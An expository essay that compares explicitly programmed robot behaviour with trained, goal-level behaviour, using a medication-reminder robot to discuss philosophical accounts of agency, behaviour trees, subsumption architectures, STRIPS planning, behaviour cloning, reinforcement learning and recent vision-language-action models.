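# Explicit rules, learned goal-level behaviour and the attribution of agency to robots

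## What is being compared, and what agency means

A home robot can get its behaviour in two ways. A programmer can write down what it should do in each situation, or engineers can train it, adjusting its control system against examples or rewards until it does what they want. Training sometimes produces behaviour that serves a goal even in situations nobody listed beforehand. This raises the philosophical question of whether such a machine acts in the sense that people and animals do, or only seems to those around it to act. The question matters most for social robots, which interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or touch, and especially for companion robots, which are social robots that makers intend for a lasting relationship with one user.

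A home robot could be built in two ways to make sure that an older woman, Ms Ferrer, takes her evening tablet. In the first, a programmer writes a single instruction to say "Take your tablet" at 20:00. The robot says this even if Ms Ferrer is asleep in her chair, has a neighbour over for coffee, or took the tablet half an hour earlier. In the second, engineers train the robot to make sure she takes the tablet, and its behaviour varies with the situation. If she is asleep, it waits until she stirs. If she has a guest, it approaches and shows the reminder on its screen to keep her heart medication private. If she has already taken the tablet, it stays where it is.

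### Two distinctions, four robots

The two robots differ in both the origin and the kind of their behaviour, so the contrast is not only between programming and learning. A programmer wrote the reminder, which is a fixed response that follows its trigger whatever else is going on. Training produced the other robot's goal-level behaviour, which changes with circumstances to bring about the same outcome.

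Both distinctions apply to a robot's policy, which maps what the robot senses, and any instruction it receives, to what it does next. The term is standard in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its own actions over time. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) quote the field's best-known textbook, which describes the system's task as learning "how to map situations to actions" so as to collect the most reward. A policy doesn't have to be learned, though, and the one line that makes the reminder speak at 20:00, for example, is also a policy.

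Crossing the two distinctions gives four versions of Ms Ferrer's robot.

| | Fixed response | Goal-level behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Programmed** | Timed reminder: says "Take your tablet" at 20:00 | Hand-written planner: holds the explicit goal "tablet taken" and searches for steps that lead there |
| **Learned** | Learned habit: brings the pill box to the armchair after the news, whatever the circumstances | Learned policy that pursues the outcome: waits, shows the message or does nothing, as the evening requires |

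The planner needs no training. A programmer gives it a goal and a description of what each available action changes, and the program works out a sequence of actions that leads from the current situation to the goal. If the pill box is in the kitchen, the sequence begins with a trip to the kitchen, although the programmer never wrote an instruction to go to the kitchen at eight.

People tend to forget the cell for learned habits. Suppose engineers recorded a carer on forty evenings, each time carrying the pill box to the armchair when the news ended, and trained a policy to reproduce those movements. If every evening went the same way, the policy may have learned the movement but not its purpose. The robot would then carry the box to the empty armchair when Ms Ferrer was in bed, and would still do so after her doctor had stopped the prescription. Psychologists call a learned response a habit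 when it persists even though its outcome is no longer wanted.

"Learned" and "goal-level" do not mean the same thing. Learned behaviour does not necessarily serve a goal, and a robot may pursue a goal even if a programmer wrote every line of its code.

It can be hard to tell from outside which cell a robot belongs in. The programmer of the reminder could add rules: if she is asleep, wait; if there is a guest, use the screen; if she has taken the tablet, do nothing. On those three evenings the patched reminder and the trained robot would behave identically. They would behave differently on an evening that nobody had planned for, such as one when the tablet rolls under the sofa. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses a "unity condition" to describe what is special about the goal-level case. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to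 many sensory inputs. Food is what these behaviours have in common, and a purely physiological description would show nothing that they share and that the animal's other behaviours lack. Bennett contrasts this with a thermostat, which closes a switch when the temperature falls below 65 degrees. Likewise, waiting by a chair, lighting up a screen and staying put are very different movements, and only their connection to the tablet makes them one kind of behaviour.

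### What agency means

Agency is the capacity to act in pursuit of goals, rather than merely move when pushed or triggered. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with an arm. When I raise my arm to reach a book, I act, but when someone lifts my wrist or a muscle spasms, the movement happens to me, though the arm may follow the same path.

Beyond this, accounts differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency* notes a very broad sense of the word, in which any two things that affect each other can count as acting on each other and agency is nearly everywhere. The reminder's loudspeaker acts on the air in that sense, which is too broad to settle anything here. Most philosophers have meant something much narrower, the capacity for intentional action. On what the entry calls the standard theory, an action is intentional when the agent's own beliefs,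 desires and intentions cause it in the right way. That definition fits adult humans well. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, objects that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms of agency. A robot that looks after a tablet would presumably be one of those elementary forms, if it is one at all.

One way round the difficulty is to divide agency into levels. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports a symposium at which the philosopher Jeff Sebo separated three. Minimal agency requires goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions, and rational agency adds the ability to reflect on these and revise them for reasons. Minimal agency is the serious candidate for Ms Ferrer's robot, since nobody suggests that it reconsiders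 its values. This level need not involve reflection, language or consciousness, although some philosophers require even a minimal agent to keep itself alive, which they think no present machine could do.

Computer scientists use the word more freely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect seven definitions from their literature, and which of the four robots qualify depends on the definition chosen. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook counts anything as an agent if it can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and acting upon that environment through ...". The timed reminder reads a clock and drives a loudspeaker, so it qualifies on a generous reading. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues required "agentic" systems to take actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance". This excludes the reminder but not necessarily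 the planner, because no one specified the trip to the kitchen, even though a programmer wrote every line of the planner's code. Read that way, the condition concerns what the robot does in a situation, whether a person or a training run produced its policy.

### Three stances towards one robot

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way of thinking about such machines that starts from the person watching them. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) considers how someone playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. It describes three strategies, or stances, all of which can be applied to Ms Ferrer's robot.

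Taking the physical stance means predicting the robot's behaviour from its material condition and the laws of nature. For example, a robot with a flat battery will not leave the charger, and one with a wheel caught in a carpet fringe will turn in circles. This stance is suited to breakdowns. In principle, everything else the robot does could be predicted the same way, but no one could carry out the calculation.

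Someone taking the design stance predicts what a thing will do from what its parts are for, ignoring what they are made of. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gives the example of an alarm clock: almost anyone can predict when it will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. The timed reminder is like an alarm clock that uses words, and anyone who knows its setting knows what it will do at 20:00.

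The design stance is much less useful for the trained robot. An engineer knows which results the training rewarded, but cannot look up a written instruction for the evening when the neighbour comes. The intentional stance helps here, and Dennett's later essay explains how to apply it. One treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in the light of those beliefs. Ms Ferrer's daughter, who knows nothing about robotics, can reason that the robot "wants" her mother to take the tablet and "knows" that she is asleep, so it will wait. In the 1971 paper, rationality means no more than optimal design relative to a goal and some constraints, and the prediction fails wherever the design falls short of that.

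Dennett regards the choice of stance as a practical one. A chess computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance, without contradicting one another. He adds that the intentional stance works regardless of what a system is made of, whether it is conscious, or where it came from. Programmers built the chess computers of 1971, but the machines had become too complex for even those programmers to predict from the design. These computers are in the same cell of the table as the planner.

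An obvious worry is that the stance applies too easily. Dennett raises it himself with the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will not move. Dennett replies that it gives us no prediction we did not already have, because we knew the lectern would do nothing and made up beliefs and desires to match.

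Ascribing a desire to the timed reminder doesn't help predict its behaviour either. Suppose the daughter says the robot wants her mother to take her tablet. If Ms Ferrer took it at half past seven in full view of the robot, the daughter should expect no reminder at eight, but the robot will give one anyway. She can say instead that the robot only wants to speak a certain sentence at eight, but then, as with the lectern, she has inferred the desire from what she already knew, in this case the timer setting.

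In Dennett's example, a simple thermostat has states that concern heat only because someone attached it to a boiler; attached to a water tank, the same mechanism would regulate the water. If the thermostat could also see occupants shivering, be told how cold it is, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, it would be harder to find another use for it. The reminder's timer could announce a bus just as well as a tablet. A robot whose behaviour depends on who is in the room, whether Ms Ferrer is awake and what is left in the pill box has far fewer possible uses, which on Dennett's account is a reason to describe its internal states as being about her and her tablet.

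### Four questions that are easy to run together

That a stance is useful to an observer is one fact, and what the robot is like may be another. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, complain that research on robots often mixes up questions of this sort, and they separate four:

- the intentional stance question: is it useful for people to predict robot behaviour by attributing it to mental states?
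- the reality question: do robots have minds?
- the belief question: do people think that robots have minds?
- the attribution question: what kinds of mental states do people ascribe to robots?

Their case for distinguishing belief from attribution rests partly on the example of Donald Duck. Viewers say he chases two chipmunks because he is angry about stolen popcorn, even though they know he has no mental states. Ms Ferrer's daughter may likewise say that the robot "thinks Mum is asleep" but answer no if asked directly whether it thinks.

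Usefulness is also separate, because people can ascribe mental states freely and still predict badly. Thellman and Ziemke propose to measure it with the false-belief task from developmental psychology. In Ms Ferrer's flat, for example, someone could move the pill box from the kitchen to the bedroom while the robot is charging in the hall, and an observer would then say where the robot will go at eight. An observer who answers "the kitchen, because it still thinks the box is there" has ascribed a false belief and used it to make a prediction that can be checked against the robot's route.

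Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, doubts that attribution and belief can be separated so cleanly. On his analysis, attributing a belief to a robot involves having beliefs about the robot. It cannot consist in saying a sentence or ticking a box on a questionnaire, since people also attribute beliefs silently. It is therefore unclear how anyone could attribute a mental state with no commitment about its reality. The daughter's commitment might be that "it thinks Mum is asleep" is true only within a kind of story, or that something non-mental, perhaps a sensor reading, makes it true. Datteri treats separately the case where she accepts the sentence only to make predictions, as one accepts a premise for the sake of argument. His analysis is a good reason to ask people what they mean by such remarks, but it does not affect the distinction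 between what the daughter believes and what the robot is.

That gap remains even on Dennett's view, which ties usefulness to reality as closely as any. In 1971 he said only that one can explain and predict an intentional system by ascribing beliefs to it, and left aside whether it really has them. By 1981 he was claiming that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs. He also insisted that anyone is free to adopt the stance, but whether it succeeds is an objective fact. Realists, who according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include most defenders of the standard theory, also require the right internal states with the right content. At the symposium that Facal reports, Anandi Hattiangadi applied this view to language models, arguing that behaving like an agent does not prove that a system has the capacities that make agency possible. Neither side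 thinks that the daughter gives the robot beliefs and desires by ascribing them to it. But for a follower of Dennett her successful predictions would be nearly enough to show that it has them, while for a realist they would be at most evidence.

Whether learning gives grounds for calling Ms Ferrer's robot an agent is a narrower form of the reality question, about agency rather than mind. It can have an answer even if nobody ever finds out whether robots have minds with experiences and feelings, because minimal agency does not require them. The belief and attribution questions cover what makes people treat the robot as an agent, and the agency they ascribe to it is attributed agency, whether or not the robot has any. People could credit a robot with agency it lacks or fail to recognise agency it has. Ms Ferrer might feel that a timed reminder with large eyes and a warm voice cares whether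 she takes her tablet. She might also see a planner in a grey box under the stairs as ordinary household equipment, even though it works out each evening how to get the tablet to her.

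## How explicit rules produce a robot's behaviour

The timed reminder and the hand-written planner differ in what their programmers wrote down. An explicit rule specifies a condition and the response to it. Programmers have found several ways to organise such rules, and some work much better than others when an evening doesn't go as expected.

### State machines and behaviour trees

A finite-state machine is a fixed list of states, of which the robot is always in exactly one, together with the events that move it from one state to another. The reminder needs only two states. In "waiting", the robot does nothing until its clock reaches 20:00, when it enters "speaking", says its sentence and returns to "waiting". If a neighbour walks in halfway through the sentence, the robot carries on, because no connection leads out of "speaking" when someone arrives. To handle guests, the programmer has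 to add a state for showing the message on the screen, and a connection to it from every state in which a guest might arrive. The number of possible one-way connections grows quickly as states are added, from twelve with four states to ninety with ten.

Behaviour trees avoid most of this wiring. Game developers introduced them to control computer characters, and roboticists adopted them. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) treats a behaviour tree as one way of writing a policy. Engineers still use them on humanoid robots, as in *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026).

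The program sends a signal, called a tick, into the root of the tree at a constant rate, say ten times a second. The tick travels down to the leaves. Some leaves are conditions, which check something and immediately return success or failure. The others are actions, which make the robot do something and return "running" until they finish. The branching points determine where the tick goes next, following rules set out in *On the Implementation of Behavior Trees in Robotics* (2021). A sequence ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. A fallback also ticks its children in order, but stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running. In an example from *Flexible Behavior Trees* (2022), a hungry person eats a sandwich or, if there is none in the refrigerator, an apple.

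As a behaviour tree, the timed reminder is a sequence of three leaves:

1. Condition: is it 20:00 or later?
2. Condition: has the robot yet to give tonight's reminder?
3. Action: say "Take your tablet" and record that the robot has given the reminder.

Without the second line, the robot would finish its sentence, start again at the next tick because it was still after 20:00, and keep repeating the sentence until midnight.

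Suppose the programmer now wants the robot to allow for sleep, guests, a tablet already taken and a change of prescription. The root becomes a fallback:

1. Condition: is it before 20:00?
2. Condition: has the robot already given tonight's reminder?
3. Condition: has the doctor changed the prescription?
4. Condition: has Ms Ferrer taken the tablet?
5. Condition: is she asleep?
6. Sequence: is a guest present? If so, show the message on the screen and record the reminder.
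7. Action: say "Take your tablet" and record the reminder.

A yes to any of the first five questions ends the tick, and the robot does nothing. If Ms Ferrer is asleep at eight, every tick stops at line 5 until she wakes, and the first tick after that reaches the reminder. The robot waits for her although the tree contains no instruction to wait. If the neighbour walks in while the robot is speaking, the next tick detects a guest at line 6 and starts the screen. The speech then stops, because an action runs only while it receives ticks. The tree doesn't need a connection for this, as a state machine would, because each tick starts again from the root.

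The same rules cause an embarrassing mistake if the screen is broken. The screen action fails, so the sequence in line 6 fails, and the fallback moves on to line 7, as it does after any failure. The robot then announces the tablet aloud in front of the neighbour. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (2024) lists the ability to test every building block separately as an advantage of trees. Such tests are useful, but testing the speech and the screen separately would not have revealed this fault, which comes from how the two lines combine.

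Each new yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible situations, so n conditions give 2ⁿ situations. Leaving aside the clock and the robot's record of its own reminders, the tree depends on four such conditions (changed prescription, tablet taken, asleep, guest present), which can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways. Ten conditions would give 1,024 situations, and twenty would give more than a million.

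The programmer does not have to write a branch for each situation. Seven lines cover all sixteen here because earlier lines override later ones. But someone still has to decide whether the response is right in every case, and such a short tree makes it easy to miss one. Suppose the doctor changed the prescription this morning and Ms Ferrer has just taken the old tablet. The tick stops at line 3 and the robot does nothing, as it would if she had taken no tablet, although this time somebody should call the doctor. The sixteen situations also leave out any condition the programmer did not think of, such as a tablet under the sofa.

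### Layers that react without a plan

According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most researchers in the mid-1980s thought that a mobile robot needed systems for sensing, planning and execution. Rodney Brooks instead built a robot's control system in layers, each of which adds a kind of behaviour to those beneath it, as described in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986). The lowest layer is a complete control system by itself. His robot was about 17 inches across and had a ring of twelve sonar sensors, which measure the distance to nearby objects.

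The lowest layer keeps the robot from touching things. It treats every point the sonar detects as the source of a push that weakens with the square of the distance. One small program adds up the pushes, and if the total is large enough, another turns the robot and drives it away. A third halts the robot if something is directly ahead. The layer produces motor commands without working out whether an obstacle is a chair or a person. With only this layer running, two people could herd the robot through doors and between rows of disk drives.

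The next layer makes the robot wander. It picks a new direction about every ten seconds, adjusts it for the pushes from obstacles, and sends the result to the motors in place of the lower layer's command. Brooks calls this replacement "suppression" and the whole design a "subsumption architecture". The lower layer keeps running, so the robot still avoids obstacles if the upper layer doesn't send a command in time.

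A further layer, which Brooks had not finished in 1986, looks for distant free space and sends the robot there. When people walked in front of the robot, it made a detour and still reached its destination, which is a modest form of goal-level behaviour. The method failed when a sonar error placed the destination behind a wall. The robot usually stopped where the pull of the destination and the push of the wall almost cancelled out. Another part of the program then detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new destination.

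Layers like these would keep a home robot from running into Ms Ferrer's armchair, but they are less suited to managing her medication. The small programs in Brooks's design send one another messages and have no shared memory, so a programmer would have to route a fact such as "the doctor stopped the tablets on Tuesday" to every part that needed it.

Brooks started by assuming that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment, and that an observer may be ascribing the complexity to the creature. Dennett (1995), in *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, gives an example from a workshop where the roboticist Maja Mataric showed a video of her robots moving through the laboratory together and remarked, "They're flocking, but that's not what they think they're doing." According to Dennett, such robots do not explicitly represent what they are doing, and do not need to.

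Rules about how each robot responds to its neighbours could produce a flock of this sort, even if none of them refers to a flock. For instance, each robot might steer away from a neighbour that is too close, steer towards one that is too far off, and otherwise keep moving. Someone watching the video could easily say that the robots were trying to stay together, but presumably only Mataric was trying to produce a flock.

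Dennett told the roboticists at the workshop that representing one's own activities deliberately and accurately sometimes makes one far more competent. A planner partly does this, since it has an explicit description of the outcome it is meant to bring about.

### A written goal and a search for the steps

Shakey was a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed between 1966 and 1972. Its basic skills ran on tables of explicit rules. To get through a door, the program went down a list of conditions, carried out the action next to the first true one, and started again from the top. If Shakey was in front of an open door, it drove through. If it was only near an open door, it lined itself up with the doorway. If its model of the world did not show whether the door was open, it took a picture. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, credit these tables with an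 "inherent perseverance". With the tables alone, though, Shakey could have achieved only goals that take a single preprogrammed action.

A program called STRIPS arranged such actions in sequence. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) describe its inputs in *STRIPS*: a model of the world in logical formulas, a goal in the same notation, and a description of each action the robot can perform. Each description, called an operator, lists what must be true before the action, which facts the action removes from the model, and which it adds. Nilsson (1984) reprints a small example with two operators in *Shakey the Robot*.

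| Operator | Must already be true | Removes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door from room A to room B | Robot is in A; the door connects A and B | Robot is in A | Robot is in B |
| Push an object through a door from room A to room B | Robot and object are in A; the door connects A and B | Robot and object are in A | Robot and object are in B |

The robot starts in room 1, a box is in room 2, and a door connects the two. The goal is to have a box in room 1. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal is already true, and fails. It then searches for an operator that would add the missing fact, and finds pushing the box through the door. The robot must be in room 2 to do that, so getting there becomes a subgoal. Going through the door achieves the subgoal, and the preconditions for that action are already met. The resulting plan is to go into room 2 and then push the box into room 1.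 If we replace the box with Ms Ferrer's pill box and room 2 with the kitchen, this is the trip to the kitchen that her planner generates on its own.

Working backwards from the goal keeps the search manageable. Nilsson and Fikes considered trying every applicable action in turn, but expected the number of possibilities to become impractically large. They also had to account for what each action leaves unchanged. An earlier system needed a separate statement that objects stay put when the robot moves, and similar statements for its other actions. STRIPS instead assumes that every fact an operator does not mention stays the same.

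A more demanding test shows why this counts as goal-level behaviour. Nilsson's report describes a planned experiment, later carried out and filmed, in which Shakey has to block a door with a box. While Shakey is in an intermediate room on its planned route, the experimenters put another box in front of the next door. Shakey's camera routines detect the obstacle, estimate its size and position, and add it to the model. The program that carries out plans then finds another way to complete the task. Shakey leaves by a different door, crosses the computer room, and enters the final room through the door it is about to block.

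The robot changed its route and still achieved the same outcome, although no programmer had written a rule for a box in that spot. The same program could also skip steps that had become unnecessary, such as the trip to the kitchen if her daughter had already brought the pill box to the armchair. Ten yes-or-no facts still describe 1,024 situations, but instead of choosing a response to each, the programmer describes every action once and the search combines them.

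Even so, programmers supplied everything the search had to work with. Shakey's initial model contained 170 formulas, which covered seven rooms, three boxes and the robot itself, among other things. The team also simplified the surroundings by using plainly painted blocks, unmarked floor tiles and lighting that largely eliminated shadows. Yet when the camera pointed steeply downwards, a routine that looked for obstacles on the floor could mistake the texture of the tiles for one, so a logically flawless plan could still depend on false information that the way was blocked. Shakey could store a plan in general form and reuse it, which the team thought might count as a form of learning, but the stored plans only recombined actions that someone had already described.

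Action descriptions are much harder to write when the actions involve people. Suppose Ms Ferrer's robot has the operator "remind her". If the programmer lists "tablet taken" as its effect, the planner will treat the job as finished once the robot has spoken, even though she may not have taken it, unless a sensor checks the pill box afterwards. If the programmer lists only "she has heard the reminder", nothing in the model connects the reminder to the goal, and the search fails. STRIPS in 1970 also could not produce a plan to remind her and ring her daughter if she refused, because its plans were simple sequences. Nilsson and Fikes left conditional branches for future work.

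The goal "tablet taken" doesn't mention privacy either, so the planner could choose to speak aloud in front of the neighbour, because that achieves the goal. A planner can find plans that its programmer never considered, but it can only take account of what is in its model. To prevent it from speaking in front of the neighbour, a programmer has to add a symbol for guests and specify what they may hear.

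### What explicit rules offer

Despite these limits, rules have advantages that a learned policy usually lacks. One is that people can inspect them. Anyone who wants to know why the robot spoke in front of the neighbour can find the reason in lines 6 and 7 of the tree. Dennett cites the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg's principle that it is much easier to predict what a machine will do when you have built its insides than to infer its insides from what it does.

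Rules also make behaviour more predictable. Given the sensor readings and the tree, a person can work out the robot's response by hand. Brooks debugged his lowest layer thoroughly and then never altered it, so every later version of the robot contained an obstacle-avoider that he had already tested. A planner is harder to predict, because finding out what it will do may require running the search. Behaviour is also somewhat less predictable when a language model interprets rules written in ordinary language, because the rules' author no longer decides what they require in each case.

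Finally, a rule has an author whom others can name and question. Somebody decided that the robot should go silent when a prescription changes, and a pharmacist could object to that rule before the robot entered the flat. Even when a planner produces a sequence of actions that nobody chose, a person wrote the descriptions the planner used. If the robot stops after one reminder while the tablet is still in its box, a programmer may have mistakenly written that reminding Ms Ferrer means she has taken it.

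## How training produces a robot's behaviour

A trained policy is usually a neural network, a long calculation that turns camera images and other inputs into movements using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It has no written rules to inspect. Training sets the weights, and engineers decide whether it should aim to match what a person did (behaviour cloning), get good results (reinforcement learning), or both. The most capable current systems use both.

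### Copying what a person did

For behaviour cloning, people first perform the task many times, often by steering the robot's arms remotely, while a computer stores the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the weights so that the policy gives a high probability to the recorded movement whenever it receives the recorded images and instruction. In symbols, it maximises

E[log π(a | o, c)]

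Here o is the observation, c is the instruction and any other context, and a is what the person did. The policy π gives that action the probability π(a | o, c), and E is the average over all recorded moments. Suppose the carer turned towards the kitchen, and the policy gives that turn a probability of 0.2, whose logarithm is −1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the logarithm rises to −0.22 and the average increases slightly. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, use this objective for a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They optimise an approximation because arm movements vary continuously and the exact probabilities are hard to compute.

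This is supervised learning, in which every example comes with its right answer. Here the feedback is the recorded action. The formula contains nothing about the tablet, so a policy that copied the carer perfectly would get a perfect score whether or not Ms Ferrer swallowed it. The robot's own actions don't enter the formula either, because the recordings are complete before it first moves.

If the robot drifts a few centimetres off the carer's path, its cameras show a view that isn't in any of the recordings. Its next movement is then a worse guess, which takes it further off the path. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) mention this well-known problem of compounding errors in *π\*0.6*, and add that a cloned policy can at best perform as well as its demonstrations.

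The behaviour that cloning produces depends heavily on how varied the demonstrations are. Forty identical evenings would produce the pill-box habit described earlier. Ai and colleagues describe a similar problem with instructions: if a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on the recordings will often ignore instructions in that scene. If engineers instead recorded carers on four hundred very different evenings, including some when Ms Ferrer was asleep and the carer waited, the policy would need to respond to many of the same cues as the carers to predict their actions well. These cues might include closed eyes or an empty pill compartment. Cloning could then produce goal-level behaviour, even though the training never measured whether anyone reached the goal.

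### Learning from results

In reinforcement learning, the robot acts and receives a number, the reward, for what happens. Training makes it more likely to act in ways that lead to a high total. The usual objective is to maximise

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …]

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. E is now the average over the ways the robot's attempts can turn out. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

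Suppose Ms Ferrer is asleep at eight, each step lasts a minute, and the robot gets a reward of 1 when she takes the tablet. If it speaks at once, she takes the tablet a minute later one time in five. If it waits twenty minutes for her to stir, she takes it nine times in ten. If an engineer sets γ at 0.99, speaking at once is worth 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.20, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.99²⁰, or about 0.74. Training would then favour waiting, although no one demonstrated it or wrote a rule for it. If the engineer sets γ at 0.9, speaking is worth 0.18 and waiting only 0.11, so the same method would produce a robot that speaks to her while she is asleep.

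The robot's own actions determine which results it can learn from. A robot that never waits will never receive the reward for waiting. Amin and colleagues call their system's exploration relatively naive, since it relies on randomness in the policy and on people stepping in to show it something new. Trial and error can also take a great many attempts. QT-Opt, an early landmark system from 2018, learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 real grasps, according to *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026).

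In practice, the two methods are less distinct. Someone can watch a robot trained to copy demonstrations, take over when it goes wrong, and add the correction to the training data, so the robot's mistakes determine which new demonstrations are added. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a slower version of this as common among the company's early customers, who collect demonstrations, train, test on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. In both versions, the training itself can still be pure copying.

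### Inside a current model

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, has about five billion weights. Around four billion of them come from Gemma 3, which Google had already trained on images and text, so the network contains some information about what a kitchen drawer looks like before it is trained on any robot data. A smaller network of 860 million weights, the "action expert", uses the larger one's internal calculations to produce the movements.

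The robot data include demonstrations on many kinds of robot, in laboratories, mock homes and real homes. Ai and colleagues added videos people filmed from their own point of view, web data such as questions about pictures, and recordings of earlier models working on their own, including their failures.

Without precautions, a model trained to copy both failed and successful attempts would average good and bad ways of doing the task. To prevent this, people label each recording with a quality score from 1 to 5 and mark the stretches that contain a mistake, and the computer adds how long the attempt took. During training, the model receives these labels along with the instruction. When the robot is working, the prompt always specifies quality 5 and no mistakes.

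Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They sorted their demonstrations by quality and speed and trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell, while those trained without labels could get worse.

When the robot is running, several parts work together.

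| Part of the π0.7 system | What it receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-level policy | Camera images, the task, earlier subtasks | The next subtask in words, such as "open the fridge door" |
| Image generator (14 billion weights) | Camera images and the subtask | Pictures of how the scene should look when the subtask is done |
| Main model with action expert | Camera images, joint positions, task, subtask, labels, generated pictures | A sequence of 50 movement commands |
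| Motor controller | Target joint positions | Commands to the motors |

Most of the robots take 50 commands a second, so a sequence covers one second. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a newly calculated sequence. If Ms Ferrer moves her hand while the robot is holding out the pill box, new images can affect its movement within about half a second.

The higher-level policy chooses the next step in a larger task, as a planner's search did for Shakey. It is another neural network with the same design as the main model, and it has no list of preconditions and effects. It learned which subtask tends to come next from recordings that people had divided into segments and described. A person can take its place and talk the robot through a task. The generated pictures are optional and supply details that words leave out, such as how to grip the handle when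 the instruction is "open the fridge door".

Other developers divide the work differently. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes a vision-language-action model paired with a separate model for reasoning about the physical world. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, a single neural system controls the company's whole humanoid robot, including its walking and balance, and the robot has unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute run without human help.

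### Homes that were not in the training data

Ms Ferrer's flat would be new to almost any robot that arrived there, so performance in familiar rooms is weak evidence of how it would manage. *π0.5* (2025) reports tests of an earlier Physical Intelligence model in three kitchens and three bedrooms of real homes that were not in its training data. The robot put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. It received a general command, such as to place the dishes in the sink, and its higher level worked out steps such as picking up a cup.

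Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 a broader test in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions to follow in order. The robot had to tidy and rearrange things, use furniture and clean up spills. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 followed a high proportion of the instructions and did much better than the two previous models, but they do not state how often they repeated each scenario.

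They measured the share of individual instructions that the robot followed, which can be higher than the share of whole jobs it finished. If a robot follows each instruction 90% of the time and failures are independent, it will complete a sequence of five only 59% of the time.

Across all the experiments, reported success rates were often above 90% for tasks in the training data and 60 to 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The lower range is impressive for a machine that no one prepared for the job, but it would not be good enough for Ms Ferrer, because a robot with an 80% success rate would fail to bring her tablet on about six evenings a month.

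One experiment comes with fuller figures. Ai and colleagues had recorded no laundry folding on a large industrial pair of arms called the UR5e, only on other robots, mostly smaller and lighter ones. They had π0.7 fold a T-shirt with the large arms anyway, using generated pictures. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten very experienced human operators, who had never folded a shirt with those arms either, made three attempts each and succeeded 80.6% of the time. (Thirty attempts cannot give exactly 80.6%, so one of those numbers is presumably slightly off, but it makes no difference to the comparison.)

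When operators folded shirts with the small robot, they often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table. On the UR5e, π0.7 gripped the shirt from straight above, which suits the larger arms better. It achieved the same outcome with a different movement, as one would expect of goal-level behaviour. But the training data included the UR5e doing other jobs, so the model may have combined a grip learned from those jobs with a folding sequence learned from the small robot.

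The same doubt applies to many claims about new tasks. Ai and colleagues admit that with so much training data, it is hard to establish what the model has never seen. Their best-known example is putting a sweet potato into an air fryer, which the robot managed only when a person talked it through the steps. As The Decoder notes in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, the team found two relevant episodes in the training data. Ai and colleagues reply that recombining familiar pieces is the essence of this kind of generalisation. They are probably right for users who only need the task done, but the earlier episodes matter more to anyone who wants to infer from a single success that the robot understands what an air fryer is for.

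Google DeepMind reports a similar drop. Its *Gemini Robotics 1.5* page gives the model progress scores, out of 1, of 0.83 for tasks like those in training, 0.70 for new tasks, and 0.54 for "action generalization", which presumably means movements unlike those in the training data. These are also the developer's own tests. New surroundings seem to be easier for the model than new tasks or movements, since it scored 0.81 for visual changes.

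### Practice on real robots

The clearest published case of a vision-language-action model improving through its own attempts is the one that Amin and colleagues described in November 2025. They began with a model that had learned from demonstrations and had it make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Each round of practice went as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task many times. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
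2. A separate network learns from all the attempts to estimate how far the robot still is from success.
3. A program uses those estimates to label each action as positive or negative, depending on whether things then went well enough compared with what the network had predicted. Human corrections always count as positive.
4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with these labels. When the robot is working, the input says "positive".

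In the last step, the policy learns to copy every recorded action, including the poor ones. It also learns which label goes with each action. The results of the robot's actions affect the training through these labels.

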